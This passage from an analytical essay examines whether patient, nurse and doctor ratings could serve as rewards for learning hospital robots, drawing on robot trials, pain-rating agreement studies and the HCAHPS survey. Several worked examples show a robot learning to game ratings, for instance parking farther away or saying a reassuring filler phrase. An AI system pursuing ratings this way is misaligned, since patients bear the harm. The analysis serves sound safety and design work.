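The patients' answers about accidents also look reasonable from their point of view, since each patient saw the robot in one supervised session and Lim and colleagues report no accident. The nurses knew that staff come out of the cubicles quickly, often carrying things, so they stood in front of the robot to see what it would do. They also warned that a patient at risk of falling might fall while reaching across the gap to the oximeter, and the videos of patients straining across that gap support that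 warning.

Nurses were not stricter about everything, though. One called the vital signs function "excellent", and the groups thought it was the most promising of the three jobs, even though videos showed patients having the most trouble with it. A robot that learned only from the nurses' opinion of that job could have missed the problem too.

The patients surveyed agreed that the robot was easy to use and disagreed that it seemed prone to accidents. Both answers favour the robot, but a habit of agreeing with survey statements could explain only the first.

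Self-blame better explains the ease rating. Lim and colleagues report that patients attributed their difficulties to their own use of the robot or to unfamiliarity with it, and only a quarter blamed insufficient instructions. Yet 40% of patients had mistaken the pain scale on the screen for a touchscreen when they were supposed to answer aloud, which sounds more like a design fault. The survey may have encouraged patients to blame themselves, because one question was "Why were you not successful on your first try?" "Why did the measurement fail?" would have been more neutral.

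### What Florence would have learned from the survey

Lim and colleagues mention a learning system only as future work. Suppose an engineer had added one and used the survey answers as its reward.

Florence would have learned little from most of the answers, because the ratings were nearly all favourable and barely distinguished one behaviour from another. The clearest complaint was about waiting, and one in five patients wanted the robot to move faster. Learning from that complaint would have made Florence drive faster, which would make sudden braking more dangerous for a nurse coming out of a cubicle. The robot might also have learned to blink more, because nineteen patients liked its face and called its blinking "cute".

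It would have had less reason to stop closer to the bed. Self-blame could even have taught it to stay away, as an invented example shows. Suppose Florence can park quickly at a distance, where the oximeter fails at first on 60% of visits, or take longer and park close, where it fails on 20%. Patients give 5 points when the first attempt works and 2 when it doesn't, and they take off half a point for the longer wait:

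- Distant: 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.2
- Close: 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 − 0.5 = 3.9

The robot learns to park close. Now suppose three in four patients blame themselves when the oximeter fails, and give 5 points anyway. The average rating after a failure rises to 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 2 = 4.25:

- Distant: 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 4.25 = 4.55
- Close: 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 4.25 − 0.5 = 4.35

Patients who blame themselves for a failed reading don't rate the robot lower for it, but they still rate it lower when they have to wait. So the robot now learns to park at a distance, where the oximeter fails three times as often, and its average rating is higher than when it parked close and patients blamed the robot.

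An engineer could avoid much of this by rewarding the robot for successful first attempts, which it can count itself. But the robot may get a reading at the first attempt even when the patient leans dangerously far out of bed, so the bedside camera would still have to record how far she leaned.

The software can record a patient's rating incorrectly even when the patient's judgement is sound. If half of patients have to repeat a pain score before the robot registers it correctly, the software could also misrecord a spoken rating of the robot, and the patient might not notice. The Star's *'Alter-Ego'* (2026) describes the robot on trial in Milan, which takes the pain level on a screen. This avoids mishearing but requires a patient who can use the screen.

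The choice of patients also limits the results. Lim and colleagues included only English speakers without physical or cognitive impairments, who had volunteered and been briefed beforehand. Older adults are the main group on a general medical ward, and nurses doubted that the robot would suit people with limited mobility, cognitive impairment or little English. A nurse manager suggested keeping it in one cubicle with younger, English-speaking patients who could walk. That would be sensible, but the robot's ratings would probably rise even though its behaviour had not improved. A robot that learned from those ratings would adapt to people who can easily lean forward.

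### Children's scores and observers' scores

*Socially-Assistive Robots Using Empathy to Reduce Pain and Distress* (Trost, Chrysilla and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial of IVEY, a small humanoid robot, with 31 children at Children's Hospital Los Angeles who were about to have a drip inserted before a scan. The researchers randomly assigned the children to three groups. All had the usual help from a child life specialist, who uses play and preparation to help children cope with hospital procedures. One group had only this help. In the second, IVEY also played a dress-up game to distract the children. In the third, it gave scripted responses to their fear and pain and practised deep breathing with them. A member of the study team operated the robot.

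The children rated their own pain and fear on picture scales at the start, immediately before the needle and at the end. Two people outside the study team later scored each child's pain from video, using checklists of behaviour such as crying and facial expression. The observers' scores rose sharply immediately before the needle. The children's own pain ratings did not change significantly, and their fear ratings fell.

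The difference between the two sets of scores does not show that the children hid their pain, because the scores describe different moments. At the second time point, the children gave their scores just before the needle, and the observers scored the insertion itself. A child who was calm beforehand and cried during the insertion would produce this pattern while reporting her pain accurately. A learning robot that asks for ratings only at quiet moments could likewise miss the effect of what it did during the painful part of a procedure.

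The children who played the dress-up game with the robot finished with the highest average pain and fear of the three groups, and Trost and colleagues concluded that further use of that version was not justified. Yet when asked whether they would recommend the robot to friends, these children gave it 7.50 on an eight-point scale, compared with 7.45 from the children who had the empathetic version. Parents were also about equally willing to recommend the two versions.

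The differences in pain between the groups were not statistically significant, so the game may have done no harm. But if IVEY had learned from recommendations, it would have had no basis for choosing between the two versions, even if one was better for the children.

Children with the empathetic robot did agree much more strongly that it had made the drip hurt less (7.45 compared with 4.88). But a child cannot know how much the same needle would have hurt without the robot, and the pain scores showed no reliable difference. The observers had also given this group the lowest pain scores at the first time point, when the robot had barely begun. None of the children in this group had previously had more than 15 drips, whereas six of the ten without a robot had. Part of the apparent benefit may therefore have come from differences between the children.

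*Effectiveness of Socially Assistive Robots in Promoting Positive Emotional Responses* (Hsu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Taiwan with 37 children recovering from tonsil or adenoid surgery. A hidden operator controlled the robot's speech and facial expressions. On ten-point scales, the children's median pain score fell from 6 to 4 during the session, and the score from a researcher who observed them fell from 3 to 1. Software that analysed the children's faces rated their expressions as negative on average in every phase, with no significant change between phases.

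A robot that used facial expressions as its reward would have found no benefit, while one that used either pain score would have found an improvement. The trial cannot show which would have been right, because a child with a sore throat may be in less pain and still look unhappy. The researchers timed the sessions between doses of painkiller, but they had no comparison group, so some of the fall in pain scores might have happened anyway. The robot also explained the pain scale to the children, and a child who had enjoyed its company may have wanted to please it by reporting less pain.

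Larger collections of trials have not settled the matter. *Socially Assistive Robots for Pain Management and Emotional Responses* (Hsu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier evidence as ambiguous. *Bringing a socially assistive robot to the paediatric emergency department* (Foster, Stinson and colleagues, 2025) reports a meta-analysis of ten trials with 815 children, which found that robots reduced anxiety and distressed attempts to avoid the needle, but found no significant effect on pain or fear.

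### Operators who avoided certain answers

Foster and colleagues developed a robot for children having a drip inserted, and tested it with 25 children in the emergency departments of two Canadian hospitals. It could dance, talk and lead breathing exercises. Planning software chose between these activities by fixed rules, using an estimate of how anxious and engaged the child was. A camera system produced an initial estimate, which a research assistant confirmed or changed on a tablet. The assistant's judgement therefore affected what the robot did next, but not the rules, which engineers changed between sessions.

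Families and staff were mostly positive in surveys and interviews, though some children found the robot "creepy". They also reported many faults, such as long pauses and songs that never played after being chosen. But the researchers found one of the most important problems in the robot's logs.

1. Certain answers on the tablet made the robot stop, because the designers wanted it to stop in situations such as a medical complication.
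2. Some operators did not understand why it was stopping, and began to avoid those answers.
3. The engineers noticed that the logged sessions never followed some of the paths they expected.
4. They discussed this with the operators, reworded the questions and explained the robot's behaviour more clearly.
5. Later logs confirmed that the operators had changed how they answered.

The operators had worked out how their answers affected the robot, and chose answers that kept it running. Learning software would have treated these answers as accurate descriptions of the child. This could become a practical problem, because Foster and colleagues expect the data they gather this way to improve their model of children's emotions. If they trained the model on the early sessions, the training data would include too few examples of situations in which the robot should stop.

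The operators were research assistants, but a busy nurse might well do the same with a robot that kept stopping. Her answers could look consistent, and only comparing them with a record of what the child was doing at the time would reveal the error.

The team also found that operators pressed the pause button more often than expected. They had not reported a problem, but were using the button to deal with interruptions that distracted the child. The engineers responded by adding a way to report that the child had lost interest. Software that treated each pause as criticism would have counted these interruptions against whatever the robot was doing at the time.

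These 25 sessions tested whether the robot was usable, not whether it helped. The researchers later ran a randomised trial that measured pain and distress, but were still analysing the results when they published their account.

### Two talking robots for adults

A trial in Paris gives better grounds for trusting patients' ratings. Blavette, Dacunha and colleagues (2025), in *Acceptability and Usability of a Socially Assistive Robot*, tested ARI, a humanoid robot that answers questions, at a day hospital for older people. In total, 65 patients and 32 relatives or friends rated it, in three waves of different people:

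| Wave | Raters | Acceptability (out of 30) | Usability (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 15.4 | 47.9 |
| 2 | 43 | 20.9 | 57.4 |
| 3 | 40 | 22.5 | 69.3 |

Engineers gave ARI a large language model before the second wave, and better speech recognition and head movements before the third. A European Commission account also attributes these changes to the developers, so ARI did not learn them from the ratings. But the ratings rose as the robot improved, and people were willing to give it low marks in the first wave, when it worked poorly. Even the final scores were below the thresholds that Blavette and colleagues used for a marketable product, 25.81 for acceptability and 72 for usability.

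Nobody reports checking whether ARI's answers were correct. The sessions took place in a quiet room and researchers accompanied participants back to the waiting area, so wrong directions would have had no consequences for them. Participants who rated the robot as more acceptable also tended to rate it as more usable (correlation 0.66). This could simply mean that a good general impression raised both scores, and it is not evidence that the answers were accurate.

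In the Dutch pilot of the talking head Furhat, rheumatology staff, including doctors, had at least checked the robot's questions, answers and source websites in advance (Van 't Klooster, Capasso and colleagues, 2026, *A GPT-reinforced social robot for patient communication*). On a scale from −3 to +3, the 21 patients rated the robot 2.13 on average and the seven professionals 1.89. The professionals gave their lowest rating, 0.8, to how exciting it was to use.

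The researchers had no control group and did not test what patients had learned from the conversation. One participant said the robot could be better at checking whether people had understood it, a useful criticism that also applies to the trial. In the University of Twente's *Social robot with AI shows promise for patient and clinician acceptance* (2026), van 't Klooster himself warned against reading the results as evidence of better care.

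People's preferences may have shaped the language model inside Furhat before its release, as with other chatbots, but van 't Klooster and colleagues do not describe any learning from these patients' or professionals' ratings.

The researchers had changed the robot after an earlier laboratory test, in which 20 people marked down its reaction time. They used a faster language model and a wired connection, and had the robot say "I will think about it" while it prepared an answer. All three changes could improve ratings, but the phrase does not make the answer arrive sooner. A robot that learned from ratings could find such phrases by itself, and its learning would not favor a real improvement over one that only made the wait feel shorter.

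### Why patients might be too kind

Courtesy is the most obvious reason. Researchers in Singapore and Paris questioned patients in person, and many people dislike criticising a project to someone who works on it. One patient in Paris apologised for sounding upset before saying that the robot had given no satisfaction at all. The apology suggests that the patient felt some pressure to be pleasant, though not enough to change the answer. Researchers could measure the effect by letting a random half of patients answer anonymously and comparing the two halves, but none of these trials reports doing this.

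Gratitude is harder to isolate, because patients who are thankful for their treatment may extend that feeling to the robot. In the Paris trial, patients' ratings of ARI did not differ significantly from their companions' ratings. If gratitude for their own treatment had strongly affected patients' ratings, they should have rated ARI higher. This is weak evidence against such an effect, because companions may be just as grateful for the patients' care.

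Patients also depend on the staff who bring the robot. Someone who will need a nurse's help to reach the toilet that night has a reason to avoid offending the nurse by criticising the robot. Foster and colleagues found that parents' trust in the hospital's staff carried over almost automatically to the robot. An independent interviewer who called after discharge could reduce patients' fear of giving offence, but would do little about this trust, because the parents believed what they said.

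Novelty can raise or lower ratings. Some people in Paris were delighted to meet a robot, while one patient said it would be easy to use once you were used to it, but not the first time. Each person in Paris and Singapore used the robot only once, so those trials can't show whether ratings would have risen or fallen with experience. Growing familiarity can't explain why later groups in Paris rated ARI higher, because people in all three waves were meeting it for the first time.

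Lim and colleagues suggest that Florence benefited from low expectations, since patients did not expect a robot to replace a nurse. This would fit with the patients' patience over failed measurements, but the researchers do not report asking them beforehand what they expected. Participants in the Dutch pilot were mildly positive when asked afterwards whether Furhat had met their expectations, but their answers cannot show how high those expectations had been.

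The improvement in ARI's scores suggests that patients can tell a much better robot from a worse one, even if courtesy or gratitude makes their ratings higher. But the Florence trial raises the possibility that patients forgive particular failures. Lim and colleagues had collected the data to test this. They found no notable relationships between survey answers and age, gender, ethnicity or education, but they do not report whether patients whose measurements were seen to fail on video rated the robot lower than patients whose measurements worked.

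## How far patients, nurses and doctors agree about pain and satisfaction

If patients rate a robot too generously, a hospital could ask nurses or doctors to act as proxy raters. Researchers have tested how well staff can judge for patients, usually by asking a patient how much something hurts and asking a member of staff to estimate the answer. These studies didn't involve robots, but they did involve the kinds of patients and staff who would rate one.

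### How far staff are from patients on pain

Staff usually rate patients' pain lower than the patients do. Staff scores were clearly lower in 62 of 80 studies from 1990 to 2016, which covered 20,496 patients. They were about the same in 17 studies and clearly higher in one. The gap tended to be larger when pain was more severe.

*Agreement of pain assessment between nurses and patients in the Emergency Department* (Modanloo, Abdollahi and Behnampour, 2011) reports a typical result from an Iranian hospital, where 36 nurses rated the pain of 100 patients lower, on average, than the patients did. At triage, the first assessment on arrival, patients rated their pain at 9.13 out of 10 on average and nurses rated it at 7.60. Later, in the treatment area, patients gave an average of 7.36 and different nurses gave 5.94.

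If the gap between nurses' and patients' scores stayed the same whatever a robot did, the robot's options would still be ranked in the right order, as with general leniency. The nurses' average fell by nearly as much as the patients' did, 1.7 points compared with 1.8. The correlation between individual scores is more worrying, at 0.61 at triage and only 0.37 later. Nurses and patients often disagreed about who was in more pain, and adding a point and a half to every nurse's score would not fix that.

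Similar average scores can also hide errors in both directions. Alotaibi, Aljahany and colleagues studied 77 patients in two Saudi emergency departments (*Differences in acute pain perception between patients and physicians*, 2022). Doctors scored the pain lower than the patient did in 70.1% of cases, higher in 16.9%, and the same in only 13.0%, although the average scores were close, at 7.0 for patients and 6.3 for doctors.

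Some of the cases in which doctors seemed to overestimate pain may have been patients' mistakes on the form. At reassessment, patients entered their pain before and after treatment on one form, and 12 of them recorded more pain afterwards. All 12 were among the patients whose pain the doctors had not underestimated, and at least 11 of them also said the treatment had been sufficient. They may have put the two numbers in the wrong boxes or read the scale backwards. If so, the doctors probably underestimated pain more than 70.1% of the time, and a robot that learned from these forms would have counted treatments that relieved pain as making it worse.

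Hsu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Pain Assessment in the Emergency Department*, filmed 279 patients at triage in Taiwan and asked five doctors to score their pain from the videos. The doctors' scores were at least two points below the patients' own for 37% of patients and at least two points above for 19%. For each extra point in the patients' scores, the doctors' scores rose by only 0.3 points on average. Masks hid part of the patients' faces, which made the task harder, but the doctors may have heard some patients say their scores aloud.

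A slope of 0.3 would give a robot only a weak signal. Suppose the pain is 2 out of 10 in a gentle transfer from bed to chair and 6 in a hurried one. If the same slope applied, doctors' scores for the two would differ by only 1.2 points. If a doctor liked the hurried transfer because it saved time, and scored its pain more than 1.2 points lower as a result, the robot would learn to prefer the hurried transfer.

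Discomfort during a procedure is closer to what a robot would have to learn about. *Clinician-reported Gloucester Comfort Scale scores underestimate patient discomfort and pain during colonoscopy* (van Bokhorst, Geerlings and colleagues, 2025) studied 243 people having a colonoscopy. At one Amsterdam clinic a nurse scored each patient's comfort from 1 to 5, and at the other the doctor who had just performed the procedure did. Patients answered a questionnaire at home, most of them within two days. Sixty patients reported moderate to severe pain, and staff underestimated it for 54 of them (90%). Staff also underestimated discomfort for 49 of the 53 patients (92%) who reported it as moderate to severe.

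This is partly because staff can match or underestimate a patient who gives the highest score but can't overestimate her. The two scales also differed, since staff counted episodes of discomfort while patients rated how strong it was. But staff gave a score of 3 or more to only 18 people in the study. Even if all 18 were among the 60 in moderate to severe pain, staff recorded at least 42 of the 60 as having mild discomfort or none. If a robot had guided the camera and learned from these scores, they would have given it little signal to treat those 42 more gently.

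Staff who spend longer with a patient seem to judge her pain better. *Comparison of different pain scoring systems in critically ill patients* (Ahlers, van Gulik and colleagues, 2008) includes 75 patients in a Dutch intensive care unit who could score their own pain. Of these, 33% gave a score of 4 or more, which the researchers counted as unacceptable pain, while nurses gave such scores to only 18%. Still, nurses came within one point of the patient's score 73% of the time, compared with 58% for researchers who had watched the patient for about a minute.

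Across the whole study, two researchers' scores were within one point of each other 94% of the time. Their scores were reliable, but the nurses' scores were more valid.

It is less clear whether seniority affects how closely staff agree with patients about pain. Solomon, in *Congruence between health professionals’ and patients’ pain ratings* (2001), reviewed earlier research and concluded that staff underestimate pain more as they gain experience. In the colonoscopy study, trainees agreed with patients more closely than qualified specialists did, though the difference could be due to chance. But in the Taiwanese study, senior doctors tended to give higher pain scores than junior ones.

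Agreement also depends on the symptom. *Discordance between clinician- and patient-reported outcomes during radiotherapy for brain metastases* (2026) compared patients' and clinicians' answers on 32 items, and patients reported worse symptoms on 27 of them. Patients and clinicians agreed most about vomiting, seizures and nausea, and least about worry, depression and drowsiness. Clinicians can see a seizure but have to ask about worry. Agreement may also look high for symptoms that hardly anyone had, because both groups then answer "none".

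### Cohen's kappa and the satisfied majority

A study of satisfaction shows that agreement is hard to interpret when nearly everyone gives the same answer. In *Inability of Physicians and Nurses to Predict Patient Satisfaction*, DeLaney, Page and colleagues (2015) asked 100 emergency patients in Alabama how satisfied they were with their nursing care, and asked their nurses to guess the patients' answers.

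| Nurse's guess | Patient satisfied | Patient neither | Patient dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 87 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Dissatisfied | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The nurses were right about 88 patients and wrong about 12. Cohen's kappa, the correction for chance applied earlier to clinicians' scores, needs the agreement to expect if the nurses' guesses had nothing to do with the patients' answers. To find it, multiply the shares of nurses and patients who used each category, then add the results:

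chance agreement = 0.87 × 0.99 + 0.11 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.862

Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.862) / (1 − 0.862) = 0.13, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. DeLaney and colleagues reported 0.11 because they used a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. Giving half credit for guesses one category off raises observed agreement to 0.93 and chance agreement to 0.921, which yields their figure.

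A low kappa doesn't establish their conclusion that emergency staff could not predict satisfaction. Suppose nurses correctly recognise 88% of satisfied patients and 88% of dissatisfied ones. If half the patients are dissatisfied, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.76. If only 1% are dissatisfied, chance agreement rises to about 86.5% and kappa falls to 0.11, although the nurses judge as well as before.

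The 88% agreement is no more informative. A nurse who guessed "satisfied" for every patient would have been right 99 times out of 100, but with a kappa of zero.

A hospital needs to know whether staff can spot the few unhappy patients, but this study included too few of them to tell. None of the 100 patients was dissatisfied with the nursing. One was neutral, and the nurse guessed this correctly. Four were less than satisfied with their doctor, and the doctors recognised three of them. If one patient in 100 is less than satisfied, researchers would need about 5,000 patients to find 50 who are.

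The same study has better evidence on whether nurses can tell when patients do not understand their discharge instructions. Thirteen patients said they did not fully understand them. Nurses' guesses matched patients' answers 82% of the time overall, but nurses thought 10 of these 13 had understood everything. On pain, nurses matched patients only 67% of the time, but kappa was higher than for understanding, at 0.39. Nurses recognised four of the 18 patients in severe pain and thought eight of the 18 had none. Neither raw agreement nor kappa shows how many of these patients the nurses missed.

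A robot that learned from the nurses' guesses about satisfaction would also have received many false reports of dissatisfaction. Nurses thought 13 patients were less than satisfied, but 12 of those patients said they were satisfied.

However, the nurses may have been right about some of the 12. Research assistants questioned patients face to face in their treatment rooms, and 45 of the 100 were being admitted to the hospital. Patients about to depend on the hospital's staff might have told an interviewer they were satisfied out of politeness, even after showing their nurse otherwise. The study cannot distinguish these cases from ones where the nurse guessed wrong.

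### When errors depend on who the patient is

 

Some of the errors vary with the patient's sex or race. *Sex bias in pain management decisions* (2024) covers 21,851 emergency patients in two countries. Doctors were less likely to prescribe pain relief to women than to men, even after the researchers adjusted for patients' reported pain. Nurses were also 10% less likely to record a woman's pain score. In a separate experiment, 109 nurses read patient descriptions and judged the women's pain to be less intense than the men's.

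*The gender pain gap in prehospital analgesia* (Schmidt, Busch and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference in treatment in 106,888 German air-rescue cases. Women and men had the same average pain score, 4.94, but 50.0% of women received opioids compared with 57.1% of men. After adjustment for injury, severity, age and the doctor's sex, women's odds of receiving an opioid were about 10% lower. Doctors may withhold an opioid for reasons other than doubting the pain, so this is weaker evidence about ratings than the experiment with nurses.

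Studies that compare scores directly are less consistent. In the Saudi study, doctors underestimated the pain of 34 out of 45 women (76%) and 20 out of 31 men (65%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The Taiwanese study found no difference by sex, though its doctors tended to score younger patients' pain lower than the patients did. The review *International perspective on healthcare provider gender bias in musculoskeletal pain management* (2026) found that staff more often considered women's pain exaggerated or less credible, but one of the studies it covers found the opposite.

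*Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others' Pain* (Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz, 2012) found that Americans, including registered nurses, assumed that Black people feel less pain than White people. *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility* (Beach, Harrigian and colleagues, 2025) searched 13 million clinical notes for language that cast doubt on what patients said. Fewer than 1% contained any, but the odds of finding it were 29% higher in notes about Black patients than in notes about White patients. The direction of such bias can vary with the observer. *Race and gender biases in assessing pain intensity and medication needs* (2024) found that Chinese observers rated East Asian people's pain lower than that of Black or White people.

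If staff took one point off every woman's pain score, a robot that used the scores to decide which patients needed the gentlest handling would underestimate women's need for it. A robot that receives fewer ratings for women also has less chance to learn what hurts them. The robot's maker couldn't fix either problem with one standard correction, because the bias varies between places and observers.

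### Patients who cannot rate dependably

Most of these studies left out the patients who would find rating hardest. DeLaney's team included only English speakers, and the Saudi researchers excluded people who couldn't understand the scale because of their language. These patients may still judge their own pain well, so they need an interpreter or a translated scale more than a proxy. Delirium, a sudden confusion that comes and goes, is harder, because a patient may give a sensible score in the morning and a meaningless one that evening.

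For patients who can't answer, staff often use observation scales, which score behaviour that may indicate pain. The Behavioral Pain Scale, for sedated patients on a ventilator, has three parts, each scored from 1 to 4:

- **Face**, from relaxed to grimacing;
- **Arms**, from no movement to permanently pulled back;
- **Breathing with the machine**, from tolerating it to being impossible to ventilate properly.

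The total runs from 3, which counts as no pain, to 12. A patient who grimaces (4), partly bends her arms (2) and coughs but mostly tolerates the ventilator (2) scores 8.

Ahlers and colleagues tested the scale on 57 ventilated patients. Two researchers gave the same score 80% of the time and never differed by more than one point, with a kappa of 0.67. But 68% of the scores were 3, the lowest possible, while nurses considered patients free of pain in only 5% of observations. The scale did not register unacceptable pain in any of the 6% of observations where nurses scored pain at 4 or more out of 10.

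The nurses' scores are an imperfect check on the scale, because nurses in the same unit had underestimated the pain of patients who could speak. If they did so here too, the scale missed more pain than a comparison with their scores would show. The researchers also observed patients at rest. Earlier studies had supported the scale for pain during procedures, which is closer to being turned by a robot.

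A learning robot rewarded for low scores on this scale could lower them by holding a patient's arms still, a problem that these tests did not cover. Drugs that paralyse muscles also make the scale unreliable, since a patient can be in pain but unable to move.

Training can make observers more consistent. In *Nurse-led preprocedural Valsalva maneuver training with a maximal expiratory pressure device* (2026), two South Korean nurses used patients' sweating, facial expressions, movements and sounds to score their discomfort. A measure of the nurses' agreement rose from 0.60 to 0.80 after they reviewed their disagreements and trained again, but this doesn't show that their scores came closer to what patients felt. *Reliability of radiotherapist assessment for radiation induced skin-toxicity* (2026) found that even visible damage can be hard to grade. Most therapists graded skin reddening consistently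 when they saw the same images again, but they agreed only fairly well with one another and were moderately accurate against a reference standard.

Pain scores for young children may depend on whether the observer is at the bedside or watching a video. *Automated Vision-Based Sensing of Paediatric Pain* (2026) used the r-FLACC scale, which scores a child's face, legs, activity, crying and response to comfort. After surgery, clinicians' and nurses' scores differed by about half a point on average, which is not negligible when typical scores were only 0 or 1. Reviewers who watched videos without knowing the other scores often gave 0. They may have missed signs visible at the bedside, or the staff may have seen pain because they expected it after an operation.

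In *Disparities in Pain Among Nursing Home Residents*, Dictus, Hoben and colleagues (2025) examined records of 617,922 US nursing home residents in their last year of life. The more severe a resident's cognitive impairment, the less likely the records were to mention pain, and the decline was steeper when residents reported it themselves than when staff did. Residents with severe dementia may have had less pain, but they may also have been less able to report it. A robot trained on these records would count fewer reports of pain as a good result in either case.

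In intensive care for brain injuries and disease, what counts as pain can depend on the nurse's interpretation. Nurses interviewed for *Nurses' Pain Assessment and Attitudes* (2026) drew on experience and intuition as well as visible signs. That may help them care for a patient they know, but it makes their ratings hard for another nurse or an engineer to check. Relatives might recognise a patient's usual expressions better than staff do, though none of these studies tested relatives as proxy raters.

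### Why the patient's word comes first for pain

Every figure for underestimation depends on the patient's own score being correct. This is a reasonable assumption because pain is an experience and no instrument measures it directly. Ahlers and colleagues note that guidelines from the International Association for the Study of Pain treat self-report as the standard. Even *AVPENet* (2026), which describes software for estimating pain from sounds, accepts self-report as the standard for patients who can communicate. If a patient says that a robot's strap hurts and three clinicians disagree, the clinicians may be right that the strap isn't damaging her skin, but they have no basis for telling her that it doesn't hurt.

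Alotaibi's team suggested that the doctors' ratings were probably more objective, because every patient whose pain they had underestimated improved after treatment. This is a weak argument, because those patients started with an average score of 8.2 and so had plenty of room to improve.

A better objection is that patients don't always report what they feel. The Taiwanese researchers cite evidence that some patients reported higher pain scores to surgeons than to nurses, perhaps to get treatment sooner. In *How and Why Patient Concerns Influence Pain Reporting*, people said they understated their pain because they thought they tolerated it better than others or believed the doctor knew better.

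Deference could mislead a robot more than toughness, because toughness lowers all of a patient's pain scores. If a patient reports less pain out of deference to a therapist who is watching, and the therapist attends only sessions with a new exercise, the robot will learn that the new exercise hurts less than it does.

Hospitals therefore have good reason to prefer patients' own ratings of pain and comfort, and to ask again when staff see signs of more pain than the patient reports. Other judgements need other raters, or measurements:

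| What needs judging | Best source | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pain or comfort, patient alert | The patient | She may defer to staff or misread the scale |
| Pain, patient sedated or ventilated | The nurse caring for her, with an observation scale | Both can miss pain, and a robot's grip can hide movement |
| Pain, young child | The child if able, with an observer at the bedside | Observers may miss pain or expect it |
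| Pain, patient with dementia | Her own answer where possible, with staff observation | Less recorded pain may mean less reporting |
| Satisfaction | The patient, questioned by someone independent of the ward | Courtesy and gratitude can raise the score |
| Worry, low mood or drowsiness | The patient | Illness may prevent her from answering |
| Understanding of instructions | A check of what she can explain or do | Patients and nurses can both overestimate it |
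| Skin damage | Trained staff who examine the skin | Staff may grade the same damage differently |
| Distance between robot and people | The robot's sensors | Sensors can fail or have blind spots |
| Recovery | Later measurements by a therapist, with the patient's account of daily life | Benefits may take weeks to appear |

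## What happened where satisfaction scores became the target

Even a rating from the right person may become less reliable once someone tries to raise it. There is no record of this with hospital robots yet, but there is in two other fields. Since 2012 the US government has tied part of hospitals' pay to patients' survey answers, and technology companies have trained chatbots on their users' approval.

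### How a patient survey came to affect hospital pay

The survey is HCAHPS, the Hospital Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs public health insurance for older Americans, began developing it with another agency in 2002. CMS's *National Implementation of the Hospital Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems* (2018) reports about 3.1 million completed surveys a year from some 4,200 hospitals. Most of the main questions ask how often something happened during the stay. CMS chose this form over asking whether patients were satisfied, though doctors and researchers often call the results satisfaction scores.

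The US government tied hospital payments to patient surveys in stages. From July 2007, hospitals had to submit survey data to receive their full annual payment increase, whatever the answers were. CMS began publishing each hospital's results in March 2008. A 2010 law then made the scores part of the payment formula, starting with patients discharged in October 2012. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* (Trinh, Fortier and Kain, 2019) reports that patients' experience made up a quarter of a hospital's performance score by 2018, alongside safety, clinical care and cost.

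Pain News Network's *Medicare Pain Questions Being Dropped in 2017* gives the three original questions about pain. Patients said whether they had needed medicine for it, how often it was well controlled, and how often staff did everything they could to help with it.

Many doctors feared that these questions rewarded hospitals for giving out opioids, strong painkillers such as oxycodone that can cause addiction and fatal overdoses. Gregory, in *Prescribing more opioids won’t affect HCAHPS scores*, quotes a doctors' campaign group that blamed the questions for "encouraging aggressive opioid use". The survey's timing added to the concern. ECRI (2017), a patient-safety organisation, pointed out that patients receive the survey between two days and six weeks after discharge. Some are still taking opioids from the hospital at that point.

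CMS officials rejected the charge at a public question session, recorded in CMS's *The HCAHPS Survey, Pain Management, and Opioid Misuse* (2016). They said that opioid prescribing had been climbing since 1999, years before the survey existed, and that drug companies had misled doctors about addiction. The questions did not mention opioids, and the pain score barely affected a hospital's payment. These are good reasons to doubt that the survey started the epidemic, but it could still have made prescribing somewhat worse after 2012.

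According to a figure from the session, the share of patients who reported that their pain was "always" well controlled rose from 67% in the results published in March 2008 to 71% in those published in December 2015. Better care or more opioids could have produced that rise. The survey's other scores also improved over the same period, and Trinh and colleagues consider it unclear whether patients had become more satisfied or hospitals had become better at managing what the survey covers.

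### Why the government removed the pain questions

The American Hospital Association (2016) asked CMS to stop basing hospitals' payments on their pain scores but to keep asking patients the questions and publishing the answers. CMS made that change and later went further than the association had asked.

| When | What changed | CMS's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of November 2016 | Pain scores stopped counting towards payment but stayed public | To remove any financial pressure that doctors might feel |
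| Discharges from January 2018 | Questions about how often staff had talked with patients about pain replaced the original ones | Caution during a national epidemic of opioid overprescribing |
| Discharges from October 2019 | The replacement questions went too | Staff might still feel pressure, and a 2018 law on opioids required the removal |

When CMS (2016) announced the first change, it said there was "no empirical evidence" that the questions influenced prescribing. It acted on the possibility of harm. This was reasonable because hospitals could still treat pain without being paid for the score.

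The replacement questions show how hard it is to write a rating that nobody can raise in the wrong way. A nurse can talk to a patient about pain without giving her any medication, yet some of the people CMS consulted thought that even these questions would push staff towards opioids. The House of Representatives passed a bill, *HR 5775*, that would have included the neglected harm in the measure. It would have allowed questions about communication only if they took into account whether staff had explained the risks of opioids and the alternatives.

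The changes did not work as an experiment because CMS changed the rules for hospitals nationwide while many states were limiting opioid prescriptions by law. If prescribing fell afterwards, it would be hard to tell which policy was responsible. CMS's *Changes to Hospital Outpatient Prospective Payment and Ambulatory Surgical Center Payment Systems* (2018), the rule that removed the last questions, also ended plans to publish the answers, so outside researchers cannot use them to compare hospitals.

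### Did opioids raise the scores?

The doctors' worry combines two claims. One is that doctors prescribed more opioids because they believed this would raise their scores. The other is that opioids did raise scores. The first could be true even if the second is false.

*Institutional Reductions in Opioid Prescribing Following Hip Arthroscopy* (Bloom, Manjunath and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey in which half of emergency doctors thought patients were more satisfied when they received opioids, and about 30% thought patient survey scores were higher. CMS complained that hospitals were using these scores to judge individual doctors, which the patient survey was never designed for. A doctor whose manager shows her a low score may feel pressure even if the effect on the hospital's income is tiny. But none of this measures how many extra prescriptions doctors write as a result.

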